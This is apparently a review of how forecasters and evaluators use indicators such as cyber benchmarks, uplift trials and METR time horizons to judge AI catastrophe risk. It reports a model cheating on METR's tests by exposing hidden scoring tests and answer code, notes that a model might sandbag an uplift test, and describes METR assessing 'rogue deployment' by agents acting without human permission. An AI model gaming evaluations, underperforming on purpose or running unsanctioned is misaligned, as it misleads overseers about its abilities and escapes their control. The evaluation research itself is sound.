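A quick filter can discard good questions. McCaslin and colleagues tested their filter by keeping two questions chosen at random from those that had ranked in the bottom half. One was whether AI systems would autonomously buy more than $1 million of goods or services a year by 2030. Superforecasters rated it the least informative of the questions for 2030, but experts rated it the second most informative out of seven. Only four experts answered it, so this is weak evidence that some of the discarded questions might have done well too.

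An incomplete list of indicators can also make forecasters too confident that a catastrophe won't happen. In a later survey of seven superforecasters, the average forecast of extinction would fall to about 0.3 times its current level if four highly rated questions all resolved "no". That drop would be reasonable if most routes to extinction passed through at least one of the four events. But if an important route bypassed them all, the forecasters would feel much safer without good reason, and the drop in their forecast would still add to the questions' measured value of information.

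### Drawing questions from people who disagree

One remedy is to interview people with different models, since one person may focus on a risk that another leaves out. FRI tried to include people who expected advanced AI soon and people who expected it later, with high and low estimates of the risk in each group. But it found experts largely through its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. It interviewed the three superforecasters partly to include more sceptics.

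The interviews produced ideas that the platforms lacked. One member of the team compared the platform questions with 31 of the experts' suggestions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In her judgement, 17 were mostly or entirely missing from the platforms.

FRI also asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for informative questions together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two sides' best questions were mostly different. Concerned participants cared most about alignment and alignment research, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong indicators for resolving the disagreement.

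A question that one group rates highly may be worth keeping even if its average score is low. In the conditional-trees study, the question the experts rated highest was whether the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. They expected the answer to remove 14.7 percent of their uncertainty, while the superforecasters expected it to remove 0.4 percent of theirs.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, and suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities. This could add a pathway that the forecaster's own model was missing.

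*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, including judgements about which questions are informative. This gives feedback within weeks instead of decades. But nobody loses points for missing a pathway that everyone else has missed, and someone who spots it early may score worse for expecting others to take it seriously.

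### Do forecasters update as they said they would?

Value-of-information calculations also assume that people can predict their own reactions. Aina, Amelio and Bruett study whether the beliefs people state in advance for each possible signal match their beliefs after seeing it. In their example, a doctor who misjudges how a test result would change her mind may order too many tests or too few. A forecaster who makes the same mistake will follow the wrong indicators.

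There is little direct evidence on this for AI catastrophes. The earliest deadline among the 13 interview questions is 2030, so McCaslin and colleagues could only propose asking participants again once the questions resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction alongside four of the indicators, and may eventually provide a larger record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up to an earlier tournament on existential risk, cannot yet show whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk, because the 2030 questions have not resolved.

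Two superforecasters have already changed their estimates for reasons outside the list of indicators. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, years before the questions were due, one raised their estimated probability of extinction from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. The other five who took part in both surveys did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have reacted to recent events or to thinking through scenarios. Both estimates rose about fourfold. For all but two of the questions in the main comparison, the group predicted a smaller average change in response to a "yes".

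Biological risk offers quicker tests. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts forecast the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The survey also aimed to record in advance how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. Asking the same people again after they see the results would directly test whether they update as they said they would.

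*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* allows a similar test. The median expert in the study put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several specified abilities. If models gain those abilities and experts raise their forecasts fivefold, this will show that the experts are consistent, but not that 1.5 percent is correct.

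To test whether an indicator improves accuracy, researchers need target events that resolve soon. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) used as targets 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as probabilities. For each target, they asked eight language models to write one indicator question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. They compared the target's average price in the 24 hours before the indicator resolved with its average price in the 24 hours after. The difference measures how much beliefs moved, though some of the movement may have had other causes.

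The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment in the window and 0.129 for the largest movement identifiable in hindsight. Five of the eight models did not do significantly better than random timing. (The study used past events, so it could not test the newest models without risking that they already knew the answers.)

Small differences in wording had a large effect on an indicator's score. One target was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. An indicator about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits, because the price moved when police arrested two people. A nearly identical indicator that also required charges scored 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, after the price had adjusted.

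Dai and colleagues then gave three other models the answers to the indicator questions and asked them to forecast the targets. With the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, the models' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions had moved the market almost as much but reduced the error only modestly. Many of its high-scoring questions concerned announcements or statements of intent, which can change people's minds even when they are weak evidence of what will happen. The researchers could discover this because the targets had resolved. Forecasters of extinction could overrate an indicator for the same reason, and they would have no outcomes to check it against.

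## Benchmarks as indicators of AI misuse risk

Before releasing a new model, AI developers similarly want to know how much harm people could do with it, for example by breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They can measure what the model can do, usually with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that gives each model a score. Many developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The benchmark score is then the proxy metric and the harm is the target outcome, but often no explicit risk model connects them.

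Cyber attacks are the easiest case to start with because criminals already commit many of them, so there are some records of how often they succeed and what they cost.

### From a test score to a damage estimate

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to supply the missing model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method in six steps:

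1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these parameters for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident records and case studies.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as evidence about the parameters.
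5. Ask experts what each parameter would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a range for the yearly damage.

Step five is the most difficult. The experts look at about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine an AI system that reliably solves it and everything easier but mostly fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal gang with this system could write a certain kind of malware. The uplift is the increase in this chance compared with the gang having no AI. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, a procedure called a Delphi study.

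The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, which lets analysts make claims such as "there is a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage". The distribution covers only what the NRC calls parameter uncertainty, so it leaves out any route of attack missing from the model.

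To test whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. He objected to all three, which is mildly reassuring about the numbers in the model. To test whether he would also notice omitted effects, they would have had to delete a step from the model and check whether he noticed it was gone.

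### Choosing a key risk indicator

Murray and colleagues have three main criteria for an indicator. It should be unsaturated, meaning that the best AI models still score well below the maximum, so the test can still distinguish between them. Researchers should accept it as a meaningful measure, which Murray and colleagues judge from citations and leaderboards. Its tasks should also be relevant to the parameter it informs, which experts in the field check before anyone makes an estimate.

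They add that, to keep the experts' job manageable, the tasks should be realistic, scored by a fixed rule, and possible to rank by difficulty.

Red-teaming, uplift studies and incident reports can also serve as indicators of misuse risk. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and in an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues think these two methods give the most comprehensive evidence, but both are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested, which a newer one soon replaces. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce for statistical analysis, and may not apply to new models either. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can rerun them on the next model.

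These criteria mostly reflect cost and convenience. None requires evidence that higher scores have gone with more real damage. Citations show only that researchers use a test, and a task can resemble a step in an attack without predicting whether criminals will manage that step against a real company. The experts have to estimate how scores relate to real damage, because there is very little data on damage that people have done with AI.

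### Nine models of cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. Many are unrealistic, and the team deliberately favoured attacks that have been common in the past. According to the methodology paper, this choice could miss new kinds of attack, but those probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

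The team considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for grading. It kept Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither covers social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines. The team found no suitable benchmark for that, so it also used scores on these technical tasks as a rough guide to social engineering.

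The nine cybersecurity experts in the Delphi study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, language models simulated the experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

With the AI systems available at the time, the estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still for AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The increase had no single main cause. In one scenario or another, AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack. It did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

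The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 percent. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is a serious weakness because the hardest tasks stand for the future systems people most want to know about. The language models gave probabilities similar to the experts' but predicted less uplift in the quantities, and they were less uncertain. Without outcomes to check the estimates against, we can't tell which group was closer to the truth.

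Cybench saturated quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of its tasks in May 2024, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60 percent by the time of the cyber report. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., July 2026) put the top score at about 93 percent and dropped the benchmark as an indicator. A mapping from Cybench scores to damage cannot register improvements beyond that point, however large.

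### One attack chain, with and without a missing pathway

An invented example shows how omitting a pathway changes the results. Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 50 ransomware attacks a year on small firms. An attack has to pass four steps. Experts estimate the chance of passing each step for gangs without AI and for gangs with a system that has a certain benchmark score. They also expect the system to increase attempts by half.

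| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gets into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Runs its software there | 50% | 60% |
| Takes control of the network | 40% | 50% |
| Locks the data and does damage | 50% | 50% |
| **Whole attack succeeds** | 3% | 6% |
| Attempts per year | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Successful attacks per year | 150 | 450 |
| **Damage at $200,000 each** | $30 million | $90 million |

According to this model, AI adds $60 million a year.

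Now suppose the gangs can also phone a firm's help desk, imitate an employee's voice, and talk someone into handing over control of the network. This replaces the first three steps. It works 2 percent of the time without AI and 10 percent of the time with it. If a gang tries both routes, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that it takes control with AI is

1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.208,

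where 0.12 is the product of the first three steps. Half of these attacks then do damage, so the overall success rate is 10.4 percent instead of 6 percent, and the yearly damage is $156 million. The same calculation without AI gives $39 million. AI therefore adds about $117 million a year, almost twice what the first model suggested.

The benchmark does not reveal this, because its tasks don't involve persuading anyone. If the next AI system were much better at imitating voices but had the same benchmark score, the risk model's estimate would not change.

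Engineers sometimes account for missing routes by adding a leak term, the probability that the event happens through a cause outside the model. Murray and colleagues agree that the term is important and do not claim to have included every path to success, but they set it to zero for simplicity. In the example, a leak of 10 percent alongside the first three steps would have given the right answer for gangs with AI. But a leak term is a kind of margin, and nothing in the model would have justified choosing 10 percent over 1 percent. One possible guide is the share of past attacks that used a route nobody had modelled.

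Another option is to split the attack into fewer steps. An expert estimating the chance that a gang takes control of a network by any means may well consider the help desk as a way in, but an expert estimating three technical steps cannot account for it in any of them. Murray and colleagues recognise this trade-off. Smaller steps are easier to match to a benchmark and show defenders where AI helps most, but they require the modeller to name particular routes and so leave others out. Modellers who want to use a benchmark as an indicator therefore have a reason to build a model that omits more routes.

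### A simulated network as the indicator

Cybench tests separate skills, while an attacker has to combine them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has built a simulated company network, called a cyber range, in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack. Anterola and colleagues think this range is the best public indicator, partly because it measures how often a model completes the whole attack, so nobody has to estimate a success rate for each step and multiply them.

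GPT-4o reportedly averaged 1.7 steps in 2024, with a smaller computing budget than later models had. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps but never finished in ten attempts. Of two models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview finished in three of ten, so the figures for individual models are rough.

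The score also depends on how much compute the agent can use. Raising the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes on the standard budget might finish for an attacker willing to pay for more compute. The range also starts every attack from the same entry point. This makes models comparable but leaves out most of the work of breaking in, one of the stages where the cyber report found the most uplift.

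Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all developers. A model should trigger stronger safeguards once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, with the budget and number of attempts fixed beforehand. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single lucky run can still trigger the safeguards.

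The result under such a rule depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that finishes 2 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of never finishing in ten attempts, but only a 13 percent chance in a hundred. A regulator could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed some positive rate, such as 5 percent, but would then have to defend that number, which Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid.

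Still, a shared rule would have treated the two April models alike. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber ability and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the range, but Anthropic had never set a cyber threshold for it to cross. An earlier version of its safety policy had left the threshold undecided, and a later one dropped the category. (This doesn't show that Anthropic took fewer precautions, only that its policy did not require any at a particular score.)

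### Turning company thresholds into expected harm

Developers have put few numbers into their thresholds. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies, according to Anterola and colleagues. But none of the cyber thresholds they compare from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI gives a figure for harm. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's describes abilities, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Only Google DeepMind specifies what to compare the harm with, which is a world without generative AI. (The thresholds for automated AI research are closer to something outsiders could calculate.)

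Anterola and colleagues try to put such thresholds on one scale by estimating the harm a model would add in a year. For each kind of attack, they use

added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × damage per success × exposure.

Exposure depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, and 2 if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. If only vetted customers are allowed access, exposure ranges from 0.001 for amateurs to 0.09 for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate users.

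In the baseline for ransomware attacks on large companies, there are 50,000 attempts a year, and half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A model at the level of Mythos Preview adds 10 percent more attempts, and 60 percent of the added attempts succeed, the same rate as on the cyber range. The result is 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of added harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm with public access is $67.9 billion.

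| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Published estimate, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Division among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Own assumption, adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2 to 20 percent | Own assumption |
| Success rate against large companies | 60 percent | Cyber range |
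| Success rate in other attacks | 0.1 to 30 percent | Own assumption |
| Exposure under each kind of release | Almost 0 to 2 | Own assumption |
| Help that AI gives to defenders | None | Own assumption |

Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates with $1 billion, the figure in a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. The law applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total, so they treat it only as a rough reference. The estimate for public access exceeds it even if the harm from cybercrime is at the bottom of its range. The estimate for vetted customers is $0.32 billion, below the reference, but they warn that this result depends on exposure values they could not source.

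The result for public access is less robust than it looks. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.65 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks, and is calculated without any benchmark score. The key risk indicator affects only the remaining quarter or so of the estimate. Under these assumptions, a model that never completed the cyber range would still add $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference, so the reference could not distinguish a dangerous model from a fairly weak one.

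Anterola and colleagues reply that attacks on large companies alone would add $18 billion, based on the 60 percent success rate from the range. They also calculate the success rate by multiplying estimates for each step, mostly from the cyber report's ransomware scenario, and get 8.4 percent. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. At the lower rate, attacks on large companies would add about $2.5 billion. If the harm from cybercrime is also at the low end of the estimates, they would add $0.5 billion, which is below the reference.

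The estimate omits other factors that could lower or raise it. Defenders can also use AI, and they may be best placed to use it against phishing, which accounts for most of the estimated harm. If their use of AI cancelled half of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The calculation also counts only extra attempts. If existing attackers used the model too and their success rate against large companies rose from 50 to 60 percent, the added harm from ransomware attacks on those companies would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

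Anterola and colleagues say their proposed threshold does not depend on these dollar figures, and that seems the right way to use them. The calculation helps identify which assumptions determine the result, but it doesn't yet establish how much harm a model would do.

### Correlated steps and Bayesian networks

Most AI risk models also treat their parameters as independent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is justified. A system that helps someone write malware probably also helps them avoid detection.

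Treating correlated steps as independent can make the risk look much too small. Suppose an attack needs five steps to succeed, and AI is equally likely to be of little use to hackers or very useful. Each step has a 20 percent chance of success in the first case and an 80 percent chance in the second. Someone who treats the steps as independent gives each a 50 percent chance and estimates a 3.1 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if AI is equally useful at every step, the attack's chance of success is either 0.03 percent or 32.8 percent, which averages to 16.4 percent.

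SaferAI's method avoids part of this problem. Its experts estimate each step for a given level of AI ability, and the simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, so an expert who thinks AI is very useful affects every step. However, the draws within each expert's ranges are independent. The method also ignores some links between the larger parameters. For example, more people might attempt an attack once it becomes more likely to succeed.

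A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. Jackson and others have proposed using one to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold. SaferAI also combines its estimates with a simple Bayesian network, but works through one attack scenario at a time. Jackson and others start from the wider system and include defences and safeguards as variables that can offset an attacker's gains. Analysts can update the network when a new test result or incident report arrives.

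This makes the estimates harder to produce. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. In the network, a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of up to 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. And it contains only variables somebody has thought of, so it would have missed the help desk too.

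### Coverage and back-testing

Jackson and colleagues report a view from the workshop that many current methods produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways AI could do harm. A lower bound can help defenders compare two safeguards, but is less useful for deciding that a model is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound.

Even calling the estimate a lower bound may claim too much, because that holds only if the model doesn't overestimate the scenarios it includes. Leaving out defensive AI raises Anterola and colleagues' estimate, while leaving out kinds of attack they did not list lowers it. As with the errors in DICE, we can't assume that the omissions all bias the estimate in the same direction.

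Analysts usually check a risk model by back-testing it, which means comparing its predictions with past events. Insurers can do this for floods, but it is harder for cyber attacks because sources disagree widely about how much damage an attack did, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether the attacker used AI. As more criminals use AI routinely, it also becomes harder to observe how they would have done without it.

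SaferAI has made a testable prediction. One of its ransomware models implies that once AI saturates BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Such an increase would be some evidence for the model, although attacks could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and its absence would be evidence against the model.

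Jackson and colleagues suggest testing risk models in parts. For example, a trial could measure how much AI helps beginners with one stage of an attack, and analysts could compare the result with the experts' estimate for that stage. They also recommend building several models with different structures. If the models give different damage estimates but all show the same safeguard preventing the most damage, a defender can still choose that safeguard. Agreement is weaker evidence about omitted effects, because all the models may have left out the same pathway. This is especially likely if their builders rely on the same experts, or on language models with similar training data.

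### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence. Cyber analysts can correct bad estimates using records of attacks, losses and software flaws. For sophisticated biological attacks, there are almost no modern attempts to count, no observed success rate and no typical number of casualties, so experts can estimate these quantities but can't check their estimates against data.

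They still sketch the structure of a model, in which an attack has several stages and AI helps mainly with the ones that depend on knowledge. Other stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill, and a low chance of success at any of these keeps the overall chance low. Anterola and colleagues warn that an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage, and a model that includes only one will underestimate the risk, as in the help desk example. They also warn that new laboratory automation may lower the practical barriers.

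Developers have mostly tested models' knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virology problems, the best models score around 52 percent, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. Models have saturated another set of questions that covers the planning stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that was unsaturated, accepted by researchers and relevant to every stage.

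Anthropic's uplift trials come closer, because they compare the plans people write with and without AI. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without AI, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model might also have detected the test and given less help than it could. Anthropic concedes in its report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, that for the lower of its two biological thresholds "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

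Only a practical trial can show whether knowledge turns into laboratory skill. Hong and co-authors ran a randomised trial with 153 novices and language models from mid-2025. Of the participants with access to the models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Someone using the knowledge tests as a proxy for uplift would probably have expected the group with access to do clearly better, since models were already outscoring experts on the virology test.

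However, the trial was too small to show that the models were useless. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

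The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Scores on the virology test rose from about 41 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 52 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. We don't know whether novices would do better with the newer models, because it's unclear how the test relates to laboratory skill. A larger trial could answer that for one generation of models, but developers would probably have released the next by the time the results came out.

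## Task length and the pace of progress as indicators of automated AI research

Evaluators have even less evidence about automated AI research than about biological weapons, because nobody has seen it happen. The worry is that AI systems will speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which will then speed it up further. Anterola and colleagues write that new models could make attacks possible faster than defenders can prepare for them, and could become harder for people to understand and control. But there is no agreed account of how much harm a given speed-up would cause. Anterola and colleagues think that a risk model like the one they built for cyber attacks isn't feasible here, because there is no precedent to base it on.

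Evaluators measure things that should change before any harm occurs: how long a task AI can complete, how fast new models improve, and how much AI research is already automated.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an AI system's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the system has an even chance of completing. The paper found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

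METR first determines how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This reduces the effect of a single slow worker. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. If METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

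In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, gives some examples. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced analyst a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after somebody has scrambled its internal representations of words takes an engineer about eight hours.

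The AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the successes and failures. Suppose they come out at 4 hours and 1. The system should then succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. With a β of 2, the 80 percent horizon would be two hours.

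A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, which AI usually finishes much faster. The system's 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

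### Using the horizon to judge danger

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model it tested in November 2025, METR used the model's time horizon to judge risk. It defined the danger as AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or that otherwise causes an explosion in AI ability. METR estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then considered how capable OpenAI's models might be six months later.

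To estimate how long OpenAI's horizons could be by April 2026, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing. It assumed that OpenAI could have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, and extended the trend from there. The worst case, taken as the 97.5th percentile of the results, was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for AI to pose a catastrophic risk through automated AI research.

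METR did not say what horizon would be high enough, but argued from what a tenfold speed-up would require. If checking and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time that people would have needed to write it, the work can't go ten times as fast, even if the AI writes instantly. AI would therefore have to do nearly all the engineering with hardly any supervision, which seemed unlikely for systems that still failed on many day-long tasks. METR also knew that AI tended to do worse in real work than on METR's tests. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, AI gave experienced programmers little or no gain in productivity even on short tasks, although horizons were already about an hour.

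This reasoning could support a conclusion that a weak model was safe, but it set no threshold for alarm about a stronger one. The calculation also depended on the trend continuing, and METR said it could not rule out a break. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of just under 12 hours, so a model from one of OpenAI's rivals came close to the April worst case two months early.

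### The limits of the horizon

The horizon varies widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. A system with a four-hour horizon on software might therefore have a horizon of only two to six minutes on these visual tasks. METR's suite consists mostly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Developers can train AI on exactly this kind of task, so scores may rise faster than ability at messier work. This would be an example of Goodhart's law even if no one cheated.

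METR's suite also has too few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, but the number that take eight hours or more rose only from 14 to 31. None takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) calculated how much its estimates depend on decisions that another analyst could reasonably have made differently.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
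|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Use another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35 percent |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15 percent |
| Correct for errors in the human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30 percent, but anywhere from 0 to 60 is possible |

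The change in the second row improves the model's record but lowers the estimate. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit has to flatten to accommodate the failures, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The fall in the first row comes almost entirely from a handful of published machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

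METR thinks the choice of tasks is a larger source of error than any of these decisions. It often widens the confidence interval to a factor of two in each direction, and sometimes more. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Even with perfect measurements, equal multiples of the horizon would not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time could therefore stay constant while the pace of progress changed.

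### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In some submissions, the model hid code to reveal the secret tests used for scoring. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

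| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. A simplified version of the curve shows why the estimates change so much. If β is 1 and all the evidence comes from 16-hour tasks, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success. A system that solves 40 percent of the tasks then has a horizon of 11 hours, compared with 64 hours for one that solves 80 percent and 304 hours for one that solves 95 percent. Once a system solves nearly all the tasks in the suite, reclassifying a modest number of attempts changes the horizon by a large factor.

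None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success can overstate that ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The problem had been small seven months earlier, when counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success would have raised its horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

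METR did not consider any of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Its reasons were that other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of others. The benchmark scores are reasonable evidence, but the trend is weaker because one of the main reasons to measure a new model is to detect a departure from the trend.

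### Judging risk without a single number

METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It separately assessed whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

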